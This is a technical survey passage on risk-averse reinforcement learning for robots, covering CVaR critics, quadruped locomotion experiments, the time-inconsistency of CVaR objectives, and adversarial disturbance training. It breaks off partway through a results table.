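*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) applies random forces to the simulated robots Hopper and Walker, which makes their motion unpredictable. A push can make the robot fall in any posture, so the danger is no longer limited to a speed or tilt that the researchers chose. The paper's agent, 1R2R, learns a model of the dynamics from the recorded data and trains on steps generated by that model, with bad outcomes made more frequent than the model predicts. It had a considerably higher CVaR than O-RAAC in these tests.

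O-RAAC also did poorly on two other tasks with random transitions. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where the effect of each drug varies from step to step, its normalised CVaR at α = 0.1 was 0.5, compared with 53.9 for 1R2R. On a task of exchanging one currency for another before a deadline, O-RAAC scored 0 and 1R2R scored 64. *One Risk to Rule Them All* suggests that O-RAAC did poorly on the HIV task because an accurate return distribution may be hard to learn from a fixed, highly random dataset. A risk-neutral method that, like 1R2R, learns a model of the dynamics scored 52.5 on the HIV task, almost as much as 1R2R, but only 28.7 on the currency task.

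## CVaR policies under actuator noise, changed physics and on legged robots

Most of the agents so far were tested under the same physics they were trained in. A robot outside the simulator may face imprecise motors, an extra load or unfamiliar ground. Several groups have tested whether a policy that learned to avoid bad outcomes in one set of conditions also performs well in another.

### Noisy motors

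In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen trained simulated robots with precise motors and tested them with noisy ones. Their critic receives the state, the action and a random number, and outputs one possible return. The program samples 51 returns this way, sorts them, treats them as evenly spaced quantiles, and trains the critic with the quantile Huber loss. Sorting ensures that the quantiles never cross, which IQN does not guarantee.

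The actor follows the gradient of the average of the lowest samples. Singh and colleagues measure caution by the fraction of best outcomes left out, which is 1 − α in the notation used here. Their 0 is therefore the ordinary mean (α = 1), and their 0.5 is α = 0.5. Their 0.1 averages the worst 90 per cent of returns (α = 0.9), in practice 45 of the 51 samples.

The tasks were BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The researchers trained each agent five times and evaluated it over 1,000 episodes, with Gaussian noise on the motor commands at four levels, including zero. On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse agent beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On HalfCheetah, the mild setting of α = 0.9 did best throughout. On Walker2d, noise degraded the risk-neutral agent most, and α = 0.5 was the most robust setting.

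More cautious agents were therefore not always more robust, and the best level of caution depended on the task. Training scores were little help in choosing that level, because the cautious and risk-neutral agents performed similarly during training. The experiment compared the cautious agents only with a risk-neutral version of the same agent, so it does not show how an adversarially trained policy would have handled the noise.

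Risk aversion also helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when there was no noise, which is hard to explain as avoidance of real risk. Both simulations are deterministic, and the learning target assumes an actor without noise, so the critic's 51 samples differ only because of its errors. Leaving out the highest samples may correct overestimates, as the second critic does in SAC.

### Heavier and lighter bodies

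Motor noise varies from step to step and partly averages out, whereas a heavier body changes every step in the same way. Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, tested agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with between half and twice the mass they had in training. The actor maximises the mean of the return distribution minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

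E[Z(s,a)] − c √Var[Z(s,a)]

plus the usual entropy bonus. (The paper calls the multiplier α.) Clavier and colleagues derive this penalty as an approximation to a worst case over changed dynamics. Their agent is a variant of SAC with several quantile critics of 25 quantiles each. To form the learning target, it pools the critics' predictions and drops the highest ones.

The best multiplier was about 5 on Hopper and about 2 on Walker2d, while on HalfCheetah too strong a penalty lowered the average return. With a suitable multiplier, the agent was more robust to changes in mass than SAC on all three robots. On Hopper and Walker2d, the penalty also made training more stable and raised the average return. Each point on the curves is a mean over only 20 episodes.

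Clavier and colleagues searched for a good multiplier using the results of the mass test itself, which an engineer cannot do before the robot carries its new load. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a larger multiplier when the ratio of the mean return to its variance is small. The ratio was about 10 on Hopper, 50 on Walker2d and 100 on HalfCheetah. But this ratio depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so the ratio halves and the rule leads to a larger multiplier, even though the ranking of actions by mean minus c standard deviations stays the same.

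These are strong penalties. If returns are normally distributed, c = 2 corresponds to CVaR at α = 0.06, and c = 5 to an α below one in a million. For other distributions, the penalised value can fall below the worst possible outcome. The robot's long stride has a mean return of 80 and a standard deviation of 45.7, so with c = 5 its penalised value is −148. Its worst return is −20, so the agent would choose a certain fall over a stride that ends in a fall one time in ten. No distortion risk measure can produce this ranking, because each is an average of the actual outcomes.

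The multipliers may also be larger than they look. The printed formula for the standard deviation sums the squared deviations without dividing by the number of quantiles. With 25 quantiles, this makes the result five times too large, so if the code follows the formula, c = 5 subtracts 25 standard deviations.

In an experiment on CartPole and Acrobot, two tasks with discrete actions, the researchers changed the length of the pole after training. An agent that used the penalty only in training did well near the original length but generalised poorly. One that used it only in testing lost less as the pole grew, but scored lower overall. The agent that used it in both phases did best.

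Clavier and colleagues do not prove that learning with this penalty converges. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) includes a clipped estimate of the standard deviation in the learning target itself, and the resulting update is a contraction, but the method has no distributional critic.

### Cautious walking with PPO

Work on real four-legged robots mostly builds on PPO, and two groups gave it a quantile critic in 2023. PPO tries out actions and makes those that turn out better than expected more probable. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, and the risk-averse version computes it with a risk measure ρ in place of the mean:

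A = r + γ ρ[Z(s′)] − ρ[Z(s)]

The critic needs only the state as input, and the actor does not depend on the critic's slope with respect to the action.

However, the update gives extra weight only to risks that are still unresolved in the next state. Suppose an action leads immediately to a fall worth −100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a safe state worth 0. Neither next state has any remaining uncertainty, so its CVaR equals its return. PPO then averages over its samples and gets −10, the risk-neutral value, whatever α is. PPO usually combines estimates that span more steps, which extends the problem. With a common setting, the average span is about 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second, and the update mostly leaves out the spread of outcomes that resolve much sooner than that.

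In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Aliengo, a 21-kilogram Unitree robot, with CVaR at α = 0.5. Training included rough ground, random pushes and up to 1 kilogram of extra mass. In the tests, the robot carried an arm of about 4.5 kilograms or walked off a high platform. The comparison policies included one trained with a wider range of random conditions and RMA, which estimates hidden properties of the robot's surroundings from its recent movements.

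| Simulated test | PPO | PPO, wider range | RMA | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before falling, fixed arm, flat ground | 19% | 23% | 32% | 99% |
| Time before falling, fixed arm, rough ground and pushes | 13% | 15% | 15% | 32% |
| Time before falling, moving arm, rough ground and pushes | 21% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
| Safe landings from 0.40 m | 14% | 21% | 44% | 93% |
| Safe landings from 0.45 m | 14% | 14% | 21% | 31% |

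The first three rows give the time as a share of the full episode. The cautious policy did best everywhere, but its large lead on flat ground shrank when several difficulties were combined. Training under a wider range of conditions did not match it. On flat ground with a ball rolling on the robot's back, the policy trained this way stayed up for only 23 per cent of the episode, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary PPO.

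It is less clear that CVaR was the cause. None of the policies in the table combines the quantile critic with a risk-neutral actor, so the critic may account for part of the gain. Shi and colleagues also added rare penalties for five warning signs, such as a steep tilt or a high joint torque, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per step. They expected these to affect the tail much more than the mean. But even if the robot exceeded all five limits at once, the average penalty would be 0.047 per step. At α = 0.5, no outcome gets more than twice its normal weight, so the effect on CVaR is at most 0.094, compared with up to 5 for following the commanded speed. The caution more likely came from the pushes and rough ground in training.

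The evidence from the real Aliengo is pictures and videos of the robot recovering from shoves and missed steps, with no counts of successes or failures.

### Refusing to climb

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy on ANYmal, a four-legged robot used in research and industrial inspection. The policy receives the shift parameter of Wang's risk measure as an input, so an operator can adjust how much risk the robot takes while it walks. The researchers commanded it to walk up steps of 27 and 41 centimetres.

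| Policy | 27 cm: refused | Failed | Succeeded | 41 cm: refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight attempts per policy at the lower step and seven at the higher one. The paper's text instead gives seven for the lower step and eight for the higher one.

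No policy could climb the high step, so the risk-averse robot was right to refuse, as it often did by standing in front of it. On the low step, which the robot could climb, the risk-seeking policy succeeded most often, but each policy had only eight attempts, so the difference could be chance. As with the car that would not merge, caution protects the robot from tasks beyond its ability without improving its performance on feasible ones.

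In simulation, the risk-averse policy walked slowly and descended a steep staircase safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking policy usually fell. Zhang and colleagues point out that training schemes of this kind typically keep one risk preference for a whole episode, so the policy gets little training in changing it partway through.

Schneider and colleagues also tried to train the robot with Ma and colleagues' DSAC, which failed to learn a proper gait. Its average return was 21.1, compared with 27.6 for Schneider and colleagues' own agent with a risk-neutral actor and 27.9 for PPO. The CVaR variant of their agent did worst among the risk-averse ones, though they trained each variant only once. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to pick up a cube. The algorithm learned the task with Wang's measure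 and with the ordinary mean, but not with CVaR. Wang's measure also did better than CVaR on Risky Ant.

### Six levels of caution on a Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, avoid this difficulty by keeping the mean return as the objective and adding a constraint on CVaR. They use PPO without a quantile critic and estimate the tail from the returns of whole stretches of walking. The weight on CVaR is a multiplier that grows while CVaR is below a threshold.

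The threshold follows a moving average of the value at risk, which is never lower than CVaR. Once returns stop improving, the agent therefore usually cannot meet the constraint, and the multiplier rises to its upper limit. The agent then in effect maximises the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR. This may be a good objective, but it does not guarantee that CVaR reaches the threshold.

The researchers trained policies at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, along with ordinary PPO, on flat ground in simulation, with ten training runs per policy. They then changed the conditions in eight ways.

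| Changed condition | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting errors in the measured speed | α = 0.05 |
| Motor commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground, up to 10 cm | α = 0.05 |
| Random pushes | α = 0.05 |
| Changed friction | α = 0.25 |
| Outdated observations, 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Changed motor gain | PPO |
| Slope of 20 degrees | PPO |

With speed errors and delays, the policy at α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of PPO. This advantage applies to two of the eight unseen environments, although the paper's summary reports it for unseen environments in general.

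Zeng and Dixit say PPO leads in the last two conditions because these are close to the training conditions. That is doubtful for the motor gain, which determines how strongly a joint corrects its position, because it ranged from 22 to 27 in training and from 10 to 50 in the test. A 20-degree slope is also a large change for a robot that has only walked on flat ground. Distance from the training conditions therefore does not seem to predict when risk aversion helps.

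Experiments on a real Unitree Go2 compared three of the policies on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Policy | Flat: reward per second | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

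On flat ground, all three policies succeeded in every trial, and caution only lowered the reward. On the ramp, the moderate policy did best, because the most cautious one took short steps and failed to climb it in 30 per cent of trials. On the grass, the most cautious policy stayed upright most reliably, but at a higher commanded speed it stopped when a cone trapped the robot's foot.

The paper reports 15 trials per policy and setting, but most of these percentages are impossible with 15 trials, while all of them are possible with 20. With so few trials, the difference between 55 and 60 per cent on the grass means little. The difference between 30 and 70 per cent on the ramp is more convincing.

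No level was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit had the robot try the three policies in turn and favour the one that earned the most reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, the robot settled on a policy within about two minutes. On the grass, it dropped α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate, because that policy earned less reward than the others.

### Practising where the tail is bad

Distributional critics are also used on walking robots for purposes other than caution. *FastDSAC* (2026) uses a Gaussian critic and an actor that maximises the mean to control simulated humanoids. In *QTOP* (2026), quantile critics help a Unitree G1 humanoid follow recorded human movements.

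In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, also leave the actor's objective unchanged. They train the policy with ordinary PPO to maximise mean reward, and use CVaR to decide what the robot should practise. Their quantile critic predicts a safety cost for tilting too far, folding the legs too close to the body, or hitting something with a thigh or shank. The program averages the highest predicted costs, with α = 0.05. Terrains and random events with a high average then come up more often in training.

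In simulation, the robot trained with CVaR succeeded in 93.1 per cent of episodes at α = 0.05, 92.3 per cent at α = 0.01, 91.8 per cent at α = 0.1 and 91.3 per cent at α = 0.2. With the mean cost instead, it succeeded in 90.4 per cent. CVaR outperformed the mean in five of six training runs, but the margin varied considerably, and the researchers caution against attributing the advantage to the tail average alone.

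The hardware results are clearer. On a step 25 centimetres high, ANYmal hit its shank in 10.7 of every 100 crossings when trained with the new method, 25.7 with the standard training schedule, and 29.0 with a schedule that favoured terrains where the robot was improving fastest. These figures average three training runs with 100 crossings each, and the new method had the fewest collisions in every run. On a staircase, another ANYmal model trained with the new method hit its shank on none of 50 trips up and down, compared with 33 of 50 under the standard schedule.

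The robot completed all 50 trips at practically the same speed as before, so it did not achieve this by holding back. The risk-averse policies on ANYmal and the Go2, by contrast, sometimes stood still. Ovinnikov and colleagues found a side effect on the single step, where the robot scuffed its feet 29.0 times per 100 crossings. That was about as often as under the standard schedule but twice as often as under the schedule based on improvement. The safety cost did not include contact with the feet, so training did not discourage the scuffing.

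## What these actors maximise over a whole episode

In every state, most of the actors described so far prefer the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR or Wang average, regardless of rewards from earlier in the episode. Zeng and Dixit's Go2 agents are an exception, because they estimate the tail from whole stretches of walking. Researchers usually score the trained agent by the CVaR of whole-episode returns, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did.

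For a risk-neutral agent, maximising the mean remaining return from every state also maximises the mean return over the episode, since raising the mean in one state never lowers it from an earlier state. This doesn't hold for CVaR, so an actor can choose the action with the best CVaR of remaining return in every state and still have a lower CVaR over the whole episode than another policy would.

### Three ways to apply CVaR over time

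Static CVaR treats the whole episode as one random outcome and measures it once, from the start:

CVaR_α[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode. The value of a state is a single number:

N(s) = CVaR_α[r + γN(s′)]

Here r and s′ are the reward and next state under the policy. Each step passes back only this number, not the distribution it was computed from.

Reapplied CVaR, which IQN and most of the later actors use, is a rule for choosing actions. In each state, the agent takes the action a with the highest

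CVaR_α[Z(s,a)]

where Z(s,a) is the full distribution of the remaining return if the agent keeps following the same rule. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, call the three versions precommitted, nested and fixed.

Nested CVaR is the easiest to optimise, because it has a Bellman equation and its best policy depends only on the current state. Static CVaR is easier to interpret, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes, but its best policy may depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

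### A coin toss and a gamble

Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a reward of either −10 or 0. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. There is no discounting, and α = 0.5.

The worst half of episodes are those in which the coin toss loses 10. In those episodes, the sure 1 gives a return of −9, while the gamble gives −10 or −6, an average of −8. Maximising static CVaR therefore means taking the gamble after a loss.

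An agent that applies CVaR again after the toss ignores the 10 it has lost. It takes the sure 1 because the worst half of the gamble returns 0, and it ends with a static CVaR of −9. The sure 1 is also better under nested CVaR, with a value of −9 against −10 for the gamble.

This is time inconsistency. Before the toss, the agent would plan to gamble after a loss, but once the loss has happened, it would choose not to gamble under the same measure at the same α.

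With α = 0.75, the reapplied agent makes the opposite mistake. The CVaR of the gamble is now 1.33, so the agent gambles however the coin landed.

| Plan | Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | Static CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 1 | −9 | −5.67 |
| Always gamble | −8 | −5.33 |
| Gamble only after a loss | −8 | −5 |
| Gamble only after a free toss | −9 | −6 |

The reapplied agent is too cautious after a loss at α = 0.5 and too bold after a free toss at α = 0.75. In the second case, the best plan also requires the agent to remember the toss.

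Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example at α = 0.1 in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. The agent receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to take the 0 has a CVaR of 0. When the agent reaches the choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0. To stick with the gamble, it would have to raise α from 0.1 to 1 at that point, because the unlucky branch makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes.

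### Missing both optima

In the coin example, the reapplied agent made the choice that maximises nested CVaR, but it does not always do so. Suppose α = 0.5, and the agent can take a sure 0.1 or enter a game that pays 1 unless two draws in a row fail. Each draw fails with probability 0.6, so the game pays nothing in 36 per cent of cases. Its CVaR is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28, which is more than 0.1, so the reapplied agent enters. The game's nested CVaR is 0, which is less than 0.1, because each draw fails more than half the time. After one failure, the worst half of the second draw's outcomes all pay 0, so the game is then worth 0. The worst half of the first draw's outcomes are all failures, so the whole game is also worth 0.

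Lim and Malik use examples of both kinds to prove that the reapplied rule can miss both optima. This can happen even when the best policy depends only on the present state, so memory is not the only problem. In the coin example at α = 0.5, always gambling needs no memory and reaches −8, but the reapplied agent does not find this policy.

Nested CVaR is often more cautious than static CVaR because its pessimism compounds from step to step, but Lim and Malik show that it can also be too optimistic. If a game pays 1 only when two draws both succeed, each with probability 0.6, it pays nothing in 64 per cent of cases, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. The nested value is 0.04.

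The loss from reapplying CVaR can be large. Zhou and colleagues let an agent face their choice between a sure −5 and a gamble twice in a row. The gamble loses 10 one time in ten and otherwise pays 100. At α = 0.1, the agent takes the −5 the second time, just as it would with a single choice. Knowing this, it also takes the −5 the first time, because gambling first and then paying 5 has a CVaR of −15. It ends with a certain −10. If it gambled twice, it would lose both times in only one episode out of a hundred, and the static CVaR would be 79. (The main figure in the paper misprints this as 7.9.)

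### Carrying a target in the state

The standard repair goes back to the mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who published it in 2011. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α[Z] = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)] }

The number b is a target for the return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. The best b is the α-quantile of Z. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise an ordinary average, which a Bellman equation can handle if the state includes how much of the target remains. After each reward r, the agent updates the target:

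b ← (b − r)/γ

In the coin example, let the agent start with a target of 1.

| Result of the toss | Remaining target | Shortfall with the sure 1 | Average shortfall with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Lost nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent gambles after a loss and takes the sure 1 after a free toss. Its average shortfall over both branches is 4.5, so the formula gives the best value at each level, 1 − 4.5/0.5 = −8 at α = 0.5 and 1 − 4.5/0.75 = −5 at α = 0.75. α affects only the choice of target at the start, and the choices after the toss depend on the target alone.

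An agent can also track the reward and discount accumulated so far, which contain the same information. Moghimi and Ku (2025) do this in *Beyond CVaR* and show how the agent's caution then changes during an episode. Apart from a correction for ties, the new α in any state is the probability that the whole episode's return will be at or below the original α-quantile. In the coin example at α = 0.5, α rises to 1 after a loss and falls to 0 after a free toss.

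### The cost in a continuous-control network

A quantile critic and an actor can use a target with little rebuilding. Differentiating the average shortfall gives this gradient for the actor's weights θ:

(1/K) Σₖ 1{Z_τₖ(s,b,a) < b} ∂Z_τₖ(s,b,a)/∂a · ∂a/∂θ, with each τₖ between 0 and 1

The actor follows the gradients of all quantiles below the remaining target, whereas a reapplied CVaR actor always follows those of the lowest fraction α. If a bad start leaves every quantile below the target, the actor becomes risk-neutral. If a very good start leaves none below it, the gradient is zero and the actor learns nothing about how to act in that situation.

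The networks must also learn how the best action changes with b. Lim and Malik warn that an agent may need to experience each step many times under different targets. The program can avoid much of this repetition by relabelling one recorded step with many targets, since the next target is simple to calculate from the reward, although the networks still have more to learn.

The range of the input is another difficulty, because with γ = 0.99, dividing an unmet target by γ at every step multiplies it by about 150 over 500 steps. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the program can clip the target to the largest possible return in either direction without loss.

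The right starting target depends on the policy's returns, so it changes during training, and the targets stored with old experience go out of date. Lim and Malik leave this as an open problem. A real robot would also have to compute its reward while it works to update the target. An ordinary policy needs no reward after training, and simulated rewards often depend on quantities a robot can only estimate, such as its exact speed.

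### Learning with a target or a memory

Lim and Malik use the target only to choose actions, and their critic still learns a single return distribution for each state and action. This keeps the network small, but it is justified only if some optimal policy needs no memory. They prove that, under a further condition on the targets, the return distribution of such a policy is a fixed point of their update, but they do not prove that learning reaches it.

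The tests used quantile networks and discrete actions. In one task, the agent makes three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over the whole episode, the riskier reward is better for α above about 0.63. But the agent that reapplies CVaR at each step avoids it in the last choice for any α below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards it has already collected. The formula for normal distributions puts these thresholds closer to 0.65 and 0.81. The new method had the higher static CVaR at every level tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, especially at low α.

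On the Atari game Asterix, Lim and Malik trained three agents of each kind for 30 million steps at α = 0.25. The agents that reapplied CVaR had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral ones, while the new method had the best CVaR overall. Dabney and colleagues had found that reapplying CVaR helped on the same game, but they measured average score. Lim and Malik measured the discounted return from the start, which depends mostly on the opening of the game.

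Zhou and colleagues instead give the critic and the policy the history of the episode. Their critic predicts the return of the whole episode, including the part already past, so the method works for any distortion risk measure. They prove that improving a policy against an accurate critic never lowers its risk measure, but repeated updates from an arbitrary starting estimate may not converge. The theory assumes that transitions are deterministic and only rewards are random, yet the history contains only states and actions. In the coin example, the agent could not tell whether it had lost the 10 unless the next state included that information.

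Of these methods, only theirs was tested on continuous control. The task was Mountain-Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with random penalties added. A recurrent network summarised the last ten steps. With large penalties, the reapplied agent hardly learned to finish the task and the new agent did much better, but with small penalties the two performed similarly. A ten-step window cannot contain all the reward since the start of a long episode, so the gain may come partly from having any memory.

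Moghimi and Ku extend the target method to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. An example is half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2. Their agent alternates between improving the policy for fixed targets and resetting the targets from the policy's returns. They prove that their objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best value.

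The coin example shows how such a procedure can stop early. An agent that always takes the sure 1 has returns of −9 and 1, and the usual definition puts its 0.5-quantile at −9. With −9 as the target, the sure 1 never falls short but the gamble sometimes does, so the agent keeps taking the sure 1. Any value between −9 and 1 is an equally valid 0.5-quantile for the current policy, and a target in that range above −8 would have led the agent to gamble.

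Moghimi and Ku compared deep quantile agents with discrete actions in a simulated trading task.

| Agent | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, trained at α = 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.44 | 0.78 |
| Reapplied, trained at α = 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.36 | 0.82 |
| Static, trained at α = 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.56 |
| Reapplied, trained at α = 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.40 |

At α = 0.5, the static agent was clearly better on the measure both were trained to optimise. At α = 0.2, the reapplied agent had a slightly better tail, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and its mean was lower.

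The results on a lunar lander in random wind were much noisier. The static agent trained at α = 0.2 had a CVaR of −13.5 at that level, compared with −18.8 for the reapplied agent, but the static agent trained for the mean reached −8.1. Training on a mixture of the mean and CVaR gave the best result, −2.9. Maximising the CVaR of the whole episode did not help much when the agent learned too little from its good outcomes.

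Muni and colleagues address a weakness in the original target method. Its agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. In tasks without an end, a learner restricted to bounded value estimates converges to zero everywhere, which says nothing about which action is better. The new version pays the agent at every step for reducing the unmet part of the target:

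max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

With a target of 4, a reward of 1 counts as 1, and a reward of 10 counts as only 4. Over an episode, these adjusted rewards add up to the starting target, if positive, minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same. The resulting update is a contraction on all bounded value functions, and a Q-learning version converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

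The program rounds the target to a grid. The paper bounds the resulting loss in CVaR by the grid spacing times γ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, this is 990 grid spacings, so the bound is small only if the grid is very fine. In the experiment, a robot on a small map avoided craters more as α fell, and the upper and lower estimates of its CVaR converged as the grid became finer. One training run covered every α, because changing α only required a different starting target. The experiment used tables of values, not neural networks, and did not show that the method works for a robot with many joints.

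### Carrying the risk level instead

The risk level α always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a target can take any value. An algorithm from 2015 therefore included the current α in the state and updated it as outcomes turned out better or worse. Researchers later found a small example in which the algorithm returns the wrong policy, and Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

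To evaluate a policy, the algorithm distributes the risk level over the possible next states in the way that gives the lowest value, but the policy also uses that level to choose its action. In the example, α is 0.5 and two next states are equally likely. The worst half of episodes passes through the first state, so its correct level is 1. But the policy takes the bad action only at levels of 0.5 or below. At level 1 it switches to another action, so the evaluation leaves out the true worst case and overestimates the CVaR.

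Godbout and Durand prove that the estimate is correct exactly when a consistent assignment of levels exists. They also prove that sometimes no single policy based on the risk level is optimal for every starting α. In the same example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the first state at a level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. The proofs cover finite problems with a fixed number of steps, and the paper includes no learning experiments.

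The method of Muni and colleagues can cover every α in one run because two agents that start at different risk levels generally reach a state with different targets, even if their risk levels are the same by then. The ANYmal policy of Schneider and colleagues also takes a risk setting as input, but it reapplies a fixed measure rather than updating the setting in response to good or bad luck during the episode. This avoids the failure that Godbout and Durand describe but gives no guarantee for the whole episode.

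### The case for reapplying CVaR

Optimising static CVaR can produce undesirable behaviour in a robot near people. Suppose a walking robot with α = 0.1 stumbles early, and the stumble alone puts the episode in the worst tenth. A static agent then becomes risk-neutral about the rest of the walk and may accept a gait that sometimes ends in a fall. After a very good start, it may have no reason to avoid a fall that would still leave its return above the target. An engineer who wants the robot to be careful in every state may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

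Discounting strengthens this argument. At 50 steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds after the start has less than 1 per cent of its original weight, so static CVaR from the start barely counts a fall a minute later. A reapplied actor restarts the discounting at every step, so the next few seconds always get full weight.

Still, this argument supports caution in every state rather than this particular rule, since nested CVaR also ignores past rewards and has a clear objective and a convergent Bellman equation. The reapplied rule can also make the whole episode much worse. In the repeated gamble of Zhou and colleagues, it improves the CVaR of the second choice from −10 to −5 but lowers that of the whole episode from 79 to −10. This is a bad trade if −10 stands for a small energy penalty, but a designer may accept it if −10 stands for an injury. Even then, a separate limit on injuries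 would express the aim more directly than adding them to the reward.

### What a stated α tells a user

For the actors in the preceding sections, α = 0.1 means that in each state the actor averages the worst tenth of the remaining returns its critic predicts. It does not mean that the policy has the best possible average over the worst tenth of episodes, and it gives no limit on how often the robot will fall.

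Even with a perfect critic, how cautious a policy is at a given α depends on which of the three versions it optimises. Gagne and Dayan simulated all three on a grid where random slips could carry the agent into a lava pit. With the same α, the nested agent went straight to the far edge before crossing. The static agent started on a riskier route but kept further from the pit later on, because surviving lowered its α. The reapplied agent was less cautious than the nested one and did not become more careful towards the end.

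Only α = 1 has the same meaning in all three versions. Within one algorithm and task, a lower α usually makes the agent more cautious, but α values are not comparable across algorithms, reward functions or episode lengths. A user can learn more by running the trained policy many times and measuring the mean and the worst tenth of whole-episode returns, and how often the robot falls or does not attempt the task.

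## Training against a learned disturbance adversary

A risk-averse actor can learn only from the disturbances that its simulator produces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) adds disturbances by training a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot in whatever way lowers its return most. The robot's own policy still maximises mean return, but under these pushes.

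### The game and its training loop

At every step, both policies receive the state. The robot's policy μ chooses torques, the adversary's policy ν chooses forces, and the simulator computes the next state from both. Whenever the robot receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. This makes it a zero-sum game, and the robot's policy should achieve

max over μ of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

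which is the highest mean return against whichever adversary is worst for it.

The researchers choose where the adversary pushes: both feet on Walker2d, the single foot on Hopper, the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah, and the pole that the cart balances on InvertedPendulum. A limit on the size of the forces sets the difficulty. At a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues treat the limit as a stand-in for the α of CVaR, with a higher limit corresponding to a smaller α.

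RARL holds the adversary fixed while it improves the robot's policy, then holds the robot's policy fixed while it improves the adversary, and repeats this 500 times on most tasks. Both updates use TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a predecessor of PPO that also limits how much each update changes the policy. The adversary has to keep learning because the robot could otherwise adapt to one pattern of pushes.

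The learned pushes make physical sense. If the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, it pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart must go faster to stay underneath. On Hopper, it holds the robot back while it is in the air and lifts it slightly while it is on the ground, which reduces the foot's grip.

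### Changed mass and friction

RARL does not vary the robot's mass or the floor's friction in training, but Pinto and colleagues expect the policy to cope with such changes because an error in the model has the same effect as an extra force. If a body's mass rises from m to m + Δm, Newton's law (m + Δm)a = F is equivalent to ma = F − Δm·a. The heavier body therefore moves like the original one with an additional force of −Δm·a, plus its extra weight. Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kilograms, so 20 per cent more mass adds about 7 newtons of weight. The argument makes transfer plausible but does not guarantee it, because an adversary with a lower force limit could not reproduce this extra weight, and Hopper's adversary pushes on the foot, not the torso.

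The researchers trained 50 policies per task at the standard masses, then tested them with the mass, the friction or both changed. The paper reports the results only in graphs. RARL's returns fell less than TRPO's as the mass moved away from its training value, and TRPO's dropped sharply when the friction changed. When both changed on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better than TRPO for most combinations of mass and friction.

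The paper does print the returns of the best policies under unchanged physics.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
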